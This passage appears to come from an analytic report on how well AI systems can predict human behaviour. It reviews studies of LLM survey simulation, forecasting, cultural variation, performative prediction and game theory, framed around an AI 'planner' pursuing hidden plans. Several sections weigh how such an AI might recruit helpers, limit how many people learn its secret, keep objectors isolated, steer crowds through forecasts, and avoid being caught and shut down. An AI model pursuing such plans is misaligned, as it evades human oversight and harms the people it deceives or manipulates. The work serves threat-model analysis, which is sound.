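Suppose two groups of 100 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their averages differ by 0.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so researchers wouldn't claim an effect. If both numbers change as they did on average in GPT-4's simulations, the gap becomes about 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.8. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large less than once in ten thousand times. The simulated experiment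 looks conclusive, although it provides no new information about people.

So these models were much better at ranking messages than at predicting whether a message works at all. If a planner tested an appeal on such a simulated crowd, the simulation would usually predict that it worked, and the planner would have to try it on real people to find out whether it did.

GPT-4 also did worse on studies involving race, reproducing 42 per cent of their main effects compared with 77 per cent in other studies. Cui and colleagues think this may be because the model was trained to avoid controversial answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear drop, so the weakness doesn't seem to be inherent to language models.

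### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, appear to exaggerate much less when asked directly for a forecast. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the effects without internet access. She kept only papers whose results first became public after a model's training cutoff. Nearly all the studies assigned people at random, and many concerned what people did, such as whether visitors to an online shop bought anything.

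She measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that different outcomes could be compared. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, and half of them were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.8 points.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the real effects were small too. A fairer test compares the models with simple rules. The table gives the average squared error for papers from May 2026 onwards, where lower is better. Part of that error arises because a different sample of people would have given slightly different results, so the last column subtracts that part for the studies that allow it.

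| Forecaster | Average squared error | With sampling luck removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

With luck removed, Astra's squared error is 62 per cent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. The clearest improvement comes after GPT-5.1, and the five newer models are hard to tell apart.

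The predicted sizes were also nearly right. For Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra, the lines relating forecasts to results had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that forecasts were the right size on average. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were fairly accurate too. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 65 per cent of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a planner can use the width of a range to decide which predictions to rely on and which to check first.

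Whether a model simulates people or forecasts the result directly seems to matter a great deal. In the tests of Chiron, Ye and colleagues had recent general models play the participants, and the simulated effects missed the real ones by between 1.3 and 3.9 standard deviations on average. Vivalt's comparable figure for Astra is 0.1. The experiments were different, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the method. But a model that just states its forecast avoids the exaggeration that comes from simulating people who are too alike.

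Vivalt's results warrant caution. The paper is a preprint, and its findings for Astra rest on 21 papers. It covers only outcomes she could match to a registered plan, and the studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. She can't fully rule out that some results leaked into the models' training. However, no model reported recalling a result from the papers she used, although some did for papers she had excluded because their findings were already public. The models also still beat the average effect in the other papers after she removed the papers they had forecast best, which are the most likely to have leaked.

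Training a model on past experiments can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train openly available models further. On studies left out of the training, the best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26 or 36 per cent better than before, depending on the version of the paper. When the training included some conditions from a study, predictions for its remaining conditions improved by 71 per cent, according to the earlier version. This suggests that a planner would gain most from trying a few messages on real people and using the results to predict responses to the rest, though people might notice that somebody was testing messages on them.

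### Choosing a message and choosing a person

This is consistent with the poor results for predicting individuals. Suppose 30 per cent of people agree to a request, and message A raises that to 33 per cent while message B raises it to 31. A planner that knows this should send A, because with a million recipients, A would get 30,000 more people to agree, compared with 10,000 for B.

The planner still has almost no idea who those 30,000 people are. If a random half of a population receives message A, receiving it explains about a thousandth of the variation in who agrees. The rest comes from everything else in people's lives, which the average effect doesn't measure. A model could therefore rank every message perfectly while its predictions had a correlation of about 0.03 with individual responses.

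Headlines often don't distinguish between predicting individuals and predicting groups. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* says the model anticipated "aggregate human response patterns", but the headline sounds as if it predicted each person's answers.

Getting better at one task can even make a model worse at the other. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models that are now old to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, which was nearly as accurate as two ordinary statistical methods that missed by 23 to 24 points. But the models' errors on the treatment effects were about twice as large as those of the statistical methods.

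They then showed the models examples of how similar people had answered. All three models became better at predicting individual answers, but their predictions of the messages' effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For one measure of environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. A developer who checked only whether the simulated answers looked realistic would have chosen the version that was worse at predicting those effects. Kolluri and colleagues also measured how well the answers matched, so the improvement they found from fine-tuning may not extend to predicting effects.

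### Answers, actions and everything else that happens

Much of the evidence that models can predict crowds concerns what people say after reading something. Americans in the *Nature* study's main collection answered survey questions about text, and Bickley limits the finding to experiments of that kind. He adds that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Cui and colleagues excluded experiments that observed behaviour, followed people over time or had them interact in groups. Predicting populations outside the United States raises further problems.

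People's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to their actions. In Li and Ji's human data, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, it was 0.39. The model seems to greatly overstate how much people act on their beliefs, and all three models made their largest errors on action. A planner with the same flaw would overestimate how much help it would get by persuading people.

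Vivalt's results suggest that these models can predict real behaviour to some extent. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an older project in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments and was right about 78 per cent of the time. It did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside the West. The experiments had already been published, so GPT-4 may have done better because their results were in its training data.

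Experiments also leave out much of what affects a message in a real campaign. Participants usually read the message because the researcher has asked them to, nobody argues with them while they read, and they answer soon afterwards. A campaign first has to get people's attention, and then rivals reply to it and friends talk about it. If people start copying one another, ρ rises and their differences stop cancelling out.

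A planner can correctly predict the effect of an action and still be unsure of the final result. Suppose 49 per cent of voters are expected to support a measure, and the planner knows that its campaign will add exactly 2 points. If ρ is 0.01, events that affect everyone will typically move the vote by 5 points in either direction. The campaign then raises the chance of a majority from about 42 per cent to about 58 per cent.

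## Do differing values defeat a model of people?

Most of the experiments in the last section tested Americans. People elsewhere may want different things, and Americans also differ among themselves. The objection to planning around people began with these differences. Nobody disputes that people differ, but the objection also requires that nobody can model the differences, and that doesn't follow.

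Differing values make the baker's customers unpredictable only if those values follow no pattern that she can learn. Suppose some of her neighbours fast during Ramadan and others give up cakes for Lent. Her sales drop twice a year, for no apparent reason until she learns of these customs. She can then predict the drops from a calendar, and in those weeks she can predict her customers better than usual.

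### How much of the difference follows a pattern

The largest body of evidence on this is the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 93,728 people in 64 countries answered standard questions in the survey's latest complete round, between 2017 and 2022. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used 10,000 of the answers, from 12 countries and to six questions. People largely agree on some of these questions and are divided on others.

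Someone who always guesses the commonest answer to each question is right 52.6 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses the commonest answer in each person's own country is right 63.2 per cent of the time. Knowing the country therefore removes a little over a fifth of the mistakes, which is a real pattern and a useful one. But more than a third of the answers still differ from the commonest one in the same country. (Six questions are few, and the second figure is slightly flattering because the guesses come from the same answers that they predict.)

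Age, sex and similar facts explain even less of the variation within a country. In the American interview study, predictions based on such facts were at best only about 3 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Most of the variation seems to be between people with similar demographics.

People also have much in common. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* describes an experiment in which Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by predicting what most people want. Always picking the more popular life is more accurate than copying another person's choice, just as always predicting yes was more accurate than copying one of Ruth's own answers.

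### What models get wrong about groups

Fadong Chen and colleagues tested how well models reproduce differences between countries, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In the title, they call simulated responses "weak proxies for human economic preferences across 74 countries". *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, apparently an earlier version of the study, explains the method. Eight models simulated about 70,000 real participants in the Global Preference Survey, which measures patience, generosity, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfair treatment. The models received each person's age, sex, location and a few other details, and answered in the local language.

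The models' answers matched those of individuals modestly well. They reproduced the survey's pattern in about 77 per cent of comparisons between men and women or between young and old, but in about 50 per cent of comparisons along cultural lines, such as how traditional a country is. Trust was the hardest to predict. Within a country, the models' predictions of which people were more trusting were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

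The fit was worse for country averages than for individuals. A model that is wrong about Kenyans in general makes the same mistake about every simulated Kenyan, and averaging can't remove a shared error. Two random halves of the simulated people gave almost identical country averages, so simulating more people wouldn't have helped. The models did better for richer countries. None of the eight is current, and newer ones may be more accurate about poorer countries.

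Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found serious errors even in the United States and Canada, which supply much of the text that models learn from. Three leading models answered questions from ten surveys as if they were members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income or employment. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored the groups and given the survey's average answer for everyone. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and they exaggerated the differences on some topics and understated them on others.

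So a planner that relied on such a model to predict how poor people or graduates would respond might do worse than one that treated everyone alike. A fixed adjustment wouldn't correct the errors, because their direction changes with the topic. Comparing models would help only a little, since Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group on the same question in different ways. The planner could at least take disagreement between models as a sign that something was wrong.

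Models seem to capture differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their beliefs. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models preserve differences in circumstances but flatten or even reverse differences in belief, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that models can do well on prominent values but still be weak on trust in institutions and on democratic process. These subjects matter to a planner with something to hide, because someone who notices a strange request will probably report it only if they trust somebody to act on the report.

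### Too many people in the middle

A model can also get a group's average right and still make its members too alike. The digital twins had this fault. Ziaei measured it across countries by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers. A ratio of 100 per cent means the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Each model received a description of about 60 words covering the person's age, sex, country, religion, and how traditional and trusting they were.

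| How the answers were predicted | Answers right | Human spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 52.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B before chatbot training | 50.3% | 122% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 60% |
| Tulu 3 70B, further trained on the survey | 57.9% | 50% |
| Commonest answer in each country | 63.2% | 0% |

Even with the descriptions, the ordinary chatbots did no better than someone who knew only the most common answer to each question. Training on other questions from the same survey made Tulu 3, an openly available model, more accurate, but it also made the model's answers more uniform. After training, the model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in real people's answers in the countries that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), but only 11 per cent in Nigeria, where its simulated people nearly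 all gave the same answers.

Simulated people vary less than real ones and tend towards stereotypes of their groups. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and similar details of 1,000 survey participants. They then checked whether each simulated person was closer to the centre of their group than the real person was. If the simulated people varied as real ones do, this would happen about half the time. It happened 81 per cent of the time for GPT-5.1 and 83 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. In both model families compared by size, the larger model did this more often.

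As with the digital twins, a sensible forecaster would do some of this too. A forecaster who always guessed the middle of each group would score close to 100 per cent on this measure. But one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate when it received the personal details and still moved 69 per cent of people towards their group's centre, so its stereotyping brought no gain in accuracy.

The details also added little for the better models. The best default set of answers, which used no information about the person, had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's own answers across the questions, and the best result with a profile was 0.62. As with Ann and Ben earlier, most of that correlation comes from knowing which questions get high answers.

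When Zhong and colleagues replaced the list of details with a conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81 to 32 per cent. That is well below half, so the simulated people were now further from the centre than the real ones. Although the model's answers were less stereotyped, they matched real people's answers slightly less well than before.

### Why chatbots favour the common answer

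One explanation is that developers train chatbots on what most people prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of people would report a colleague's theft. A developer shows raters two answers, "report it" and "don't report it", and each rater prefers the one he or she would give. "Report it" then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. If the developer rewards the model for giving the winning answer, and nothing else in the training counteracts this, the model will learn to say "report it" every time. Its answers will then leave out the view of the other 40 per cent, even though the raters expressed it.

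Ye and colleagues, who built Chiron, suggest that this helps explain the distortion, along with the pressure on chatbots to sound helpful and socially acceptable. Their results loosely fit that explanation. Three stronger commercial models exaggerated the effects of experiments more than the model they started from, which missed the real effects by 0.8 standard deviations on average. But the four models differ in many ways besides how much their makers trained them to please people.

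Ziaei's comparison is cleaner because it follows one model through its training. Before any chatbot training, the spread of Llama's answers was 122 per cent of people's. In the first stage, the model learned to follow instructions by imitating examples, and the spread fell to 59 per cent while accuracy rose by less than a point. Only the next stage used preferences between answers, and it restored a little of the spread. So the majority's preferences can't be the main cause of the narrowing in this case. Perhaps the example answers were too alike, because people had chosen them all to show how a good assistant should reply.

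The usual way of scoring predictions also favours uniformity. If 60 per cent of people say yes and a model can't tell which ones, it can be right 60 per cent of the time by always predicting yes. If it instead predicts yes for a random 60 per cent, its predictions match the real split but are right only 52 per cent of the time. A developer who rewards correct predictions will therefore get a model that always predicts yes. This trade-off between accuracy and realism will remain as long as models can't tell people apart, even if they improve in other ways.

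### Will better models fix it?

A planner doesn't have to accept the trade-off, because a model can give probabilities instead of picking one answer. An estimate that sixty per cent of people would say yes can be correct about the group without being false about any individual. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models of a new kind that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options. They compared these with eight language models on household spending, economic games and hiring. The best of the new models came closer to the variety of human responses in all three, but in the games they were worse at identifying the most common response.

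Making an existing chatbot more random doesn't work as well. When Ziaei made the survey-trained Tulu 3's word choices more random, under 4 per cent of its answers changed and the spread went from 50 to 51 per cent, because the model had put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the human distribution of answers backfired, cutting its spread from 73 to 21 per cent. Mixing in answers from an unaligned model helped somewhat, but the spread for Nigeria was still only 36 per cent of the human spread.

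Other remedies look more promising. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study that recommends using models not yet trained as chatbots, or models trained specifically to simulate behaviour. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes people to a model by the values they expressed in a survey, and finds that this improves predictions for whole populations, especially in countries that models represent poorly.

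The loss of variety therefore looks mostly temporary, since the same model's answers varied too much before its chatbot training and too little afterwards. Gaps in data about particular groups may last longer, because even a better model can't recover answers that nobody has collected. Someone has to ask Nigerians what they think, but the lack of data doesn't show that they are impossible to model. Predicting which member of a group will break the pattern is harder still, and none of these remedies helps much with it.

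### One objector, one helper

Suppose a plan involves a thousand people, and each has a one in a thousand chance of objecting in a way that ends it, for example by going to a journalist with proof. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With ten thousand people it is about 0.005 per cent. Suppose another plan needs only one willing helper, and each person has a one in a thousand chance of being willing. By the same calculation, the chance of finding a helper is about 63 per cent among a thousand people and about 99.995 per cent among ten thousand.

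| Number of people | Nobody objects | At least one helps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

These figures come from the number of people, but differences between people also make silence less likely. Suppose that 999 of the thousand would never object and one certainly would. The average chance of objecting is still one in a thousand, but the chance of silence drops from 37 per cent to zero. If people decide independently, silence is most likely, for a given average chance of objecting, when everyone has the same chance. Differences raise the chance of finding a helper for the same reason.

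A planner that could identify the one objector could leave her out, and the differences in values would then help it. The evidence on individual prediction suggests that identifying her would be difficult. Involving fewer people would be easier, and the first row of the table shows how much safer that is.

Fear can remove the protection. Suppose there is an even chance that something frightens all ten thousand people so badly that none of them would speak. The chance that nobody speaks is then at least 50 per cent, not 0.005 per cent. Ten thousand people with very different values protect a society much less when they have the same employer and the same reasons to keep quiet.

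Many plans need someone to help and nobody to expose them. Suppose an AI contacts strangers one at a time, and each has a one in a thousand chance of helping, a one in a thousand chance of exposing the AI, and otherwise ignores the message. The AI has at best an even chance of finding a helper before somebody exposes it, however many people it contacts. If exposure is ten times as likely as help, that chance falls to at best one in eleven. A larger and more varied population makes both happen sooner, but it doesn't change which is more likely to happen first.

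A model with too little variety also misleads a planner most about rare responses. Suppose the urge to object follows a bell curve, and only the most determined person in a thousand acts on it. A simulation with the right average but half the spread would predict about one objector in three billion people. Even with 87 per cent of the spread, the highest share that the survey-trained Tulu 3 reached for any country, it would predict about one in 5,000. An AI that relied on such a simulation would involve far too many people in its secret. That would probably get it caught, though perhaps only after it had harmed people.

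### Two crowds with the same average

One person's objection may not be enough. A clerk who complains alone can lose his job while everyone else carries on, and many people will join a protest only once others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of this, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose a hundred people work in an office, and each will walk out once a certain number of others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 walks out unprompted, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, until the whole office has left. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person walks out and nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of the staff would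 be unlikely to detect that change, and a model that predicted their average perfectly could still miss the difference in outcome.

Everything in the example depends on one person, but large crowds can tip in a similar way. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve, and the average person joins once 25 per cent of the crowd has. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the protest stops growing at about 4 per cent of the crowd. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the second crowd has a few more people willing to go first, and they bring in the next group.

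A model that had the right average but only half the spread of the second crowd would predict that almost nobody moves, which is completely wrong. Most crowds aren't so close to a tipping point, and with a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points the same mistake would make no practical difference. But a planner can't tell how close a crowd is to tipping unless it knows how varied the people are, which is what present chatbots are worst at.

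Thresholds matter only if people can see what others are doing. Ten thousand employees who each think they are the only one with doubts may all stay at their desks. A planner that could keep objectors from hearing about one another would therefore face less risk from the boldest of them.

Differing values protect people against plans that need thousands of them to keep a secret or a restless crowd to stay quiet. They help a planner who needs only one accomplice and can ask many people without attracting attention, or who wants to start a movement and needs a few people to go first. An AI could choose a plan that differing values help, if one were available, but it would still need everyone who turned it down to say nothing.

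## What happens when people react to being predicted?

A forecast about people can change what they do once they hear it. A prediction that affects the behaviour it is about is called reflexive. Some reflexive predictions are self-defeating. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it so prominently that the visitor watches it. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

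### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would change the outcome. He thought the same problem affected all predictions about society.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, gave the standard reply in 1954. They accepted that a public forecast changes what happens, but argued that a forecaster can allow for the change and announce a number that will still be correct.

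Suppose the baker puts a sign in her window each morning saying what share of her thousand neighbours she expects that day. People dislike queues, so a higher number keeps more of them away. If the sign gives a share p, the share who come is 0.6 − 0.3p. When she announces 60 per cent, only 42 per cent come. When she announces 42 per cent, about 47 per cent come. To find a forecast that comes true, she needs the p for which

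p = 0.6 − 0.3p

This gives 1.3p = 0.6, so p is about 0.46. If she announces 46 per cent, 46 per cent come.

The general proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The line showing how people react starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the line has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this idea to more dimensions.

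### What can go wrong

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that finding it requires knowing exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose half the baker's neighbours ignore her sign and come with probability 0.6. The share who come is then 0.6 − 0.15p, so if she announces 46 per cent, 53 per cent come. The correct forecast is now 52 per cent, but she can work that out only if she knows how many people ignore the sign.

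The proof also assumes that the reaction is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think real reactions rarely satisfy this. Jumps are common when people act on a cut-off. For example, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. Even without such cut-offs, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

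*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a simple example in which the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly. If the forecast chance of an event is 50 per cent or less, the real chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and if the forecast is above 50 per cent, the real chance is one point lower. No single forecast can therefore be right. But a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 per cent and a number very slightly higher will be right on average, because the two errors cancel out. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can be calibrated in this way however people react, and that a forecaster can learn to make them efficiently.

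Such forecasts may still be useless. In the example, the event happens about half the time and the forecast always says about 50 per cent, so the forecaster's Brier score (where 0 is perfect) is about 0.25. Announcing 0 per cent would reduce the real chance to 1 per cent and the score to 0.01. The forecaster therefore scores much better by pushing people towards predictable behaviour than by honestly forecasting about 50 per cent.

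How people react also depends on whether they want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", such as drivers avoiding traffic jams, and people who do the same "trackers", such as savers joining a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could have made a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how far people believe it. With trackers, the outcome depends on whether they believe the forecaster at all. If everyone believes an announcement that savers will empty a bank tomorrow, they will empty it, even if the bank was sound. So a planner that people trusted could cause an event by forecasting it.

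### Learning from behaviour that has changed

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using past data to estimate how people respond to things like inflation, then using those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's past responses depended on what they expected under the old policies, so a new policy could change how they respond. Suppose the baker has occasionally cut her prices without warning, and each time sold 20 per cent more bread. If she now cuts them every Friday, some customers will wait until Friday to buy what they would have bought on Thursday, so she can no longer rely on the 20 per cent figure. Similarly, records of how officials responded to rare bribes may be a poor guide to how they would respond if bribes became common.

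Many economists responded by assuming that people's expectations already match the economic model's predictions, which is known as rational expectations. John Muth introduced this idea in 1961, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces it back to the 1954 proofs. The paper adds that Modigliani and Simon both took a negative view of rational expectations, even though their work helped to support it.

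Machine-learning models can also change the behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and so charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Developers usually deal with changes in people's behaviour by retraining the model on newer data. But if the model caused the changes, each retrained version will change people's behaviour again.

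The baker example shows when this process settles. Suppose she doesn't know how her neighbours react, and each morning she announces the share who came the day before. The table compares the mild reaction above with a stronger one, in which the share who come is 1.1 − 1.2p (but never below 0 or above 1). Every column starts with an announcement of 60 per cent. The last column also uses the stronger reaction, but the baker announces the average share over all the days so far.

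| Day | Mild reaction, yesterday's share | Strong reaction, yesterday's share | Strong reaction, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 47% | 64% | 51% |
| 4 | 46% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 46% | 71% | 50% |
| 6 | 46% | 25% | 50% |

With the mild reaction, she soon reaches the correct forecast without knowing the formula. With the strong one, a correct forecast also exists, at 50 per cent, but using yesterday's result as today's forecast takes her further and further from it. Eventually she alternates between forecasting that nobody will come and forecasting that the whole neighbourhood will.

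Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, so a higher γ means that the data determine the best model more precisely. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. When the baker uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. ε is 0.3 for the mild reaction and 1.2 for the strong one.

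Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is why the baker's error in the first column shrinks to three-tenths of its size each day. If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but the proof no longer guarantees it, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

Later work shows that strong reactions can be a problem for any method. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ rises above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for that problem in general. The change is sharp, since fast methods exist when the ratio is only very slightly above 1. These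 results concern the worst case for models with many parameters, and a baker with one number to choose could find the right one by trial and error.

Farina and Perdomo get around this difficulty by keeping all the models that a learning method produces along the way and choosing one at random each time. Any method works if, in hindsight, its average performance is nearly as good as that of the best fixed model on the same data. The resulting mixture is stable however people react, even if their behaviour changes abruptly. The last column of the table shows a simple case in which learning from all past data works in this way.

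A model is stable if no other model would better fit the data it has already influenced, but it may still not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing a model's errors by learning what people do now and reducing them by steering people into more predictable behaviour. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers an AI that only makes predictions, is scored on their accuracy, and influences the world through them. In the 50 per cent example above, such a system would earn its best score by steering people.

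How much this limits an AI that plans around people depends on how strongly people react, which these proofs can't establish. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their simulation but assumed a formula for how borrowers would respond.

### Opponents who try to be unpredictable

Someone who thinks an AI is working against them has a reason to make its predictions fail, unlike the baker's neighbours, who don't care whether her forecast is right. The simplest model of this is a game called matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The predictor wins a point if the coins match, and the other player wins a point if they differ.

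Suppose the second player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. A predictor that notices can always show heads, winning 60 per cent of rounds and losing 40 per cent, which gains it an average of 0.2 points a round. If the second player instead chooses heads and tails with equal probability, no predictor can gain on average, however intelligent it is, provided that it can't see the coin before choosing or tamper with it. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

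People are bad at making random choices in their heads. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine at Bell Labs that played matching pennies by looking for simple habits, such as whether a player who had just won tended to repeat the same choice. It usually beat its human opponents. When people make up a series of coin tosses, they also tend to avoid long runs and switch between heads and tails too often.

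Showing each side half the time is therefore not enough to be unpredictable. A player who switches 60 per cent of the time will show heads and tails equally often, but a predictor who always bets on a switch will still gain 0.2 points a round on average. That predictor has only a 60 per cent chance of winning a single round, but about a 97 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. This weakness is most useful to an AI that deals with the same person many times, and much less useful for guessing what a guard will do on one night.

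Two clever opponents may be unable to predict each other even if neither deliberately acts at random. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the points in matching pennies with treats, such as an ice cream or a bag of crisps. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose Ann wins when the coins match and Ben wins when they differ. If Ann predicts that Ben will show tails, she will show tails too. But if Ben is also good at predicting, he will foresee this and show heads, which makes her prediction wrong.

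The players could escape this loop if one of them chose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both choices seem equally good. If the value of each treat could be any number in some range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young prove that in games of this kind, at least one player never learns to predict the other, however they learn from past play and however far ahead they think.

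This result is stronger than the usual remark that people are complicated, but it gives people only limited protection from being predicted. It requires both players to be perfectly rational, and Ben defeats Ann's prediction only because he can anticipate her. A person who can't anticipate an AI couldn't defeat its predictions this way. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may still see regular patterns in how often each player chooses heads, even though the players can't predict each other.

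### Playing well without predicting

A planner facing an opponent may not need to predict them. It can use what game theorists call a minimax strategy, the one with the best average result against the opponent's most damaging reply. In matching pennies, this means choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose an intruder can enter a building by the front or back door, and a guard can watch only one of them. Getting in by the front is worth 2 to the intruder, getting in by the back is worth 1, and meeting the guard is worth 0. The intruder's minimax strategy is to use the front a third of the time. If the guard is at the front, the intruder averages ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. If the guard is at the back, the intruder averages ⅓ × 2, which is also ⅔. The intruder can count on this average without knowing anything about the guard's habits.

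The drawback is that the intruder doesn't benefit from the guard's mistakes. If the guard watches each door half the time, the minimax strategy still earns ⅔, but an intruder who knew this could always use the front and earn 1. Predicting the guard can therefore improve the intruder's result, but the intruder can earn ⅔ without it.

This approach has worked well in poker. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. It had developed its basic strategy by playing against itself, not by studying how people play. Overnight it repaired weaknesses that its opponents had been probing, but its play was mainly designed to be hard to exploit, so it didn't need to model what any of the four was thinking.

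Two-player poker suits this method unusually well because whatever one player wins, the other loses. In dealings between people, both sides can gain. An official who takes a bribe benefits from it, for example, so a planner that assumed she was trying to do it as much damage as possible would never offer one. The guarantee also fails with more than two sides, because several can combine against one. Programs have since beaten professionals at six-player poker, so the method can work without the guarantee, but the players weren't allowed to form alliances.

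A minimax strategy also can't turn a bad position into a good one. Suppose the intruder loses 10 instead of nothing when he meets the guard. The best mixture of front and back now guarantees an average of only about −4.3, so he should stay at home. Similarly, an AI that people could easily catch and shut down might do better by not trying, even if it could play as well as possible against them.

### Hidden predictions and suspicious people

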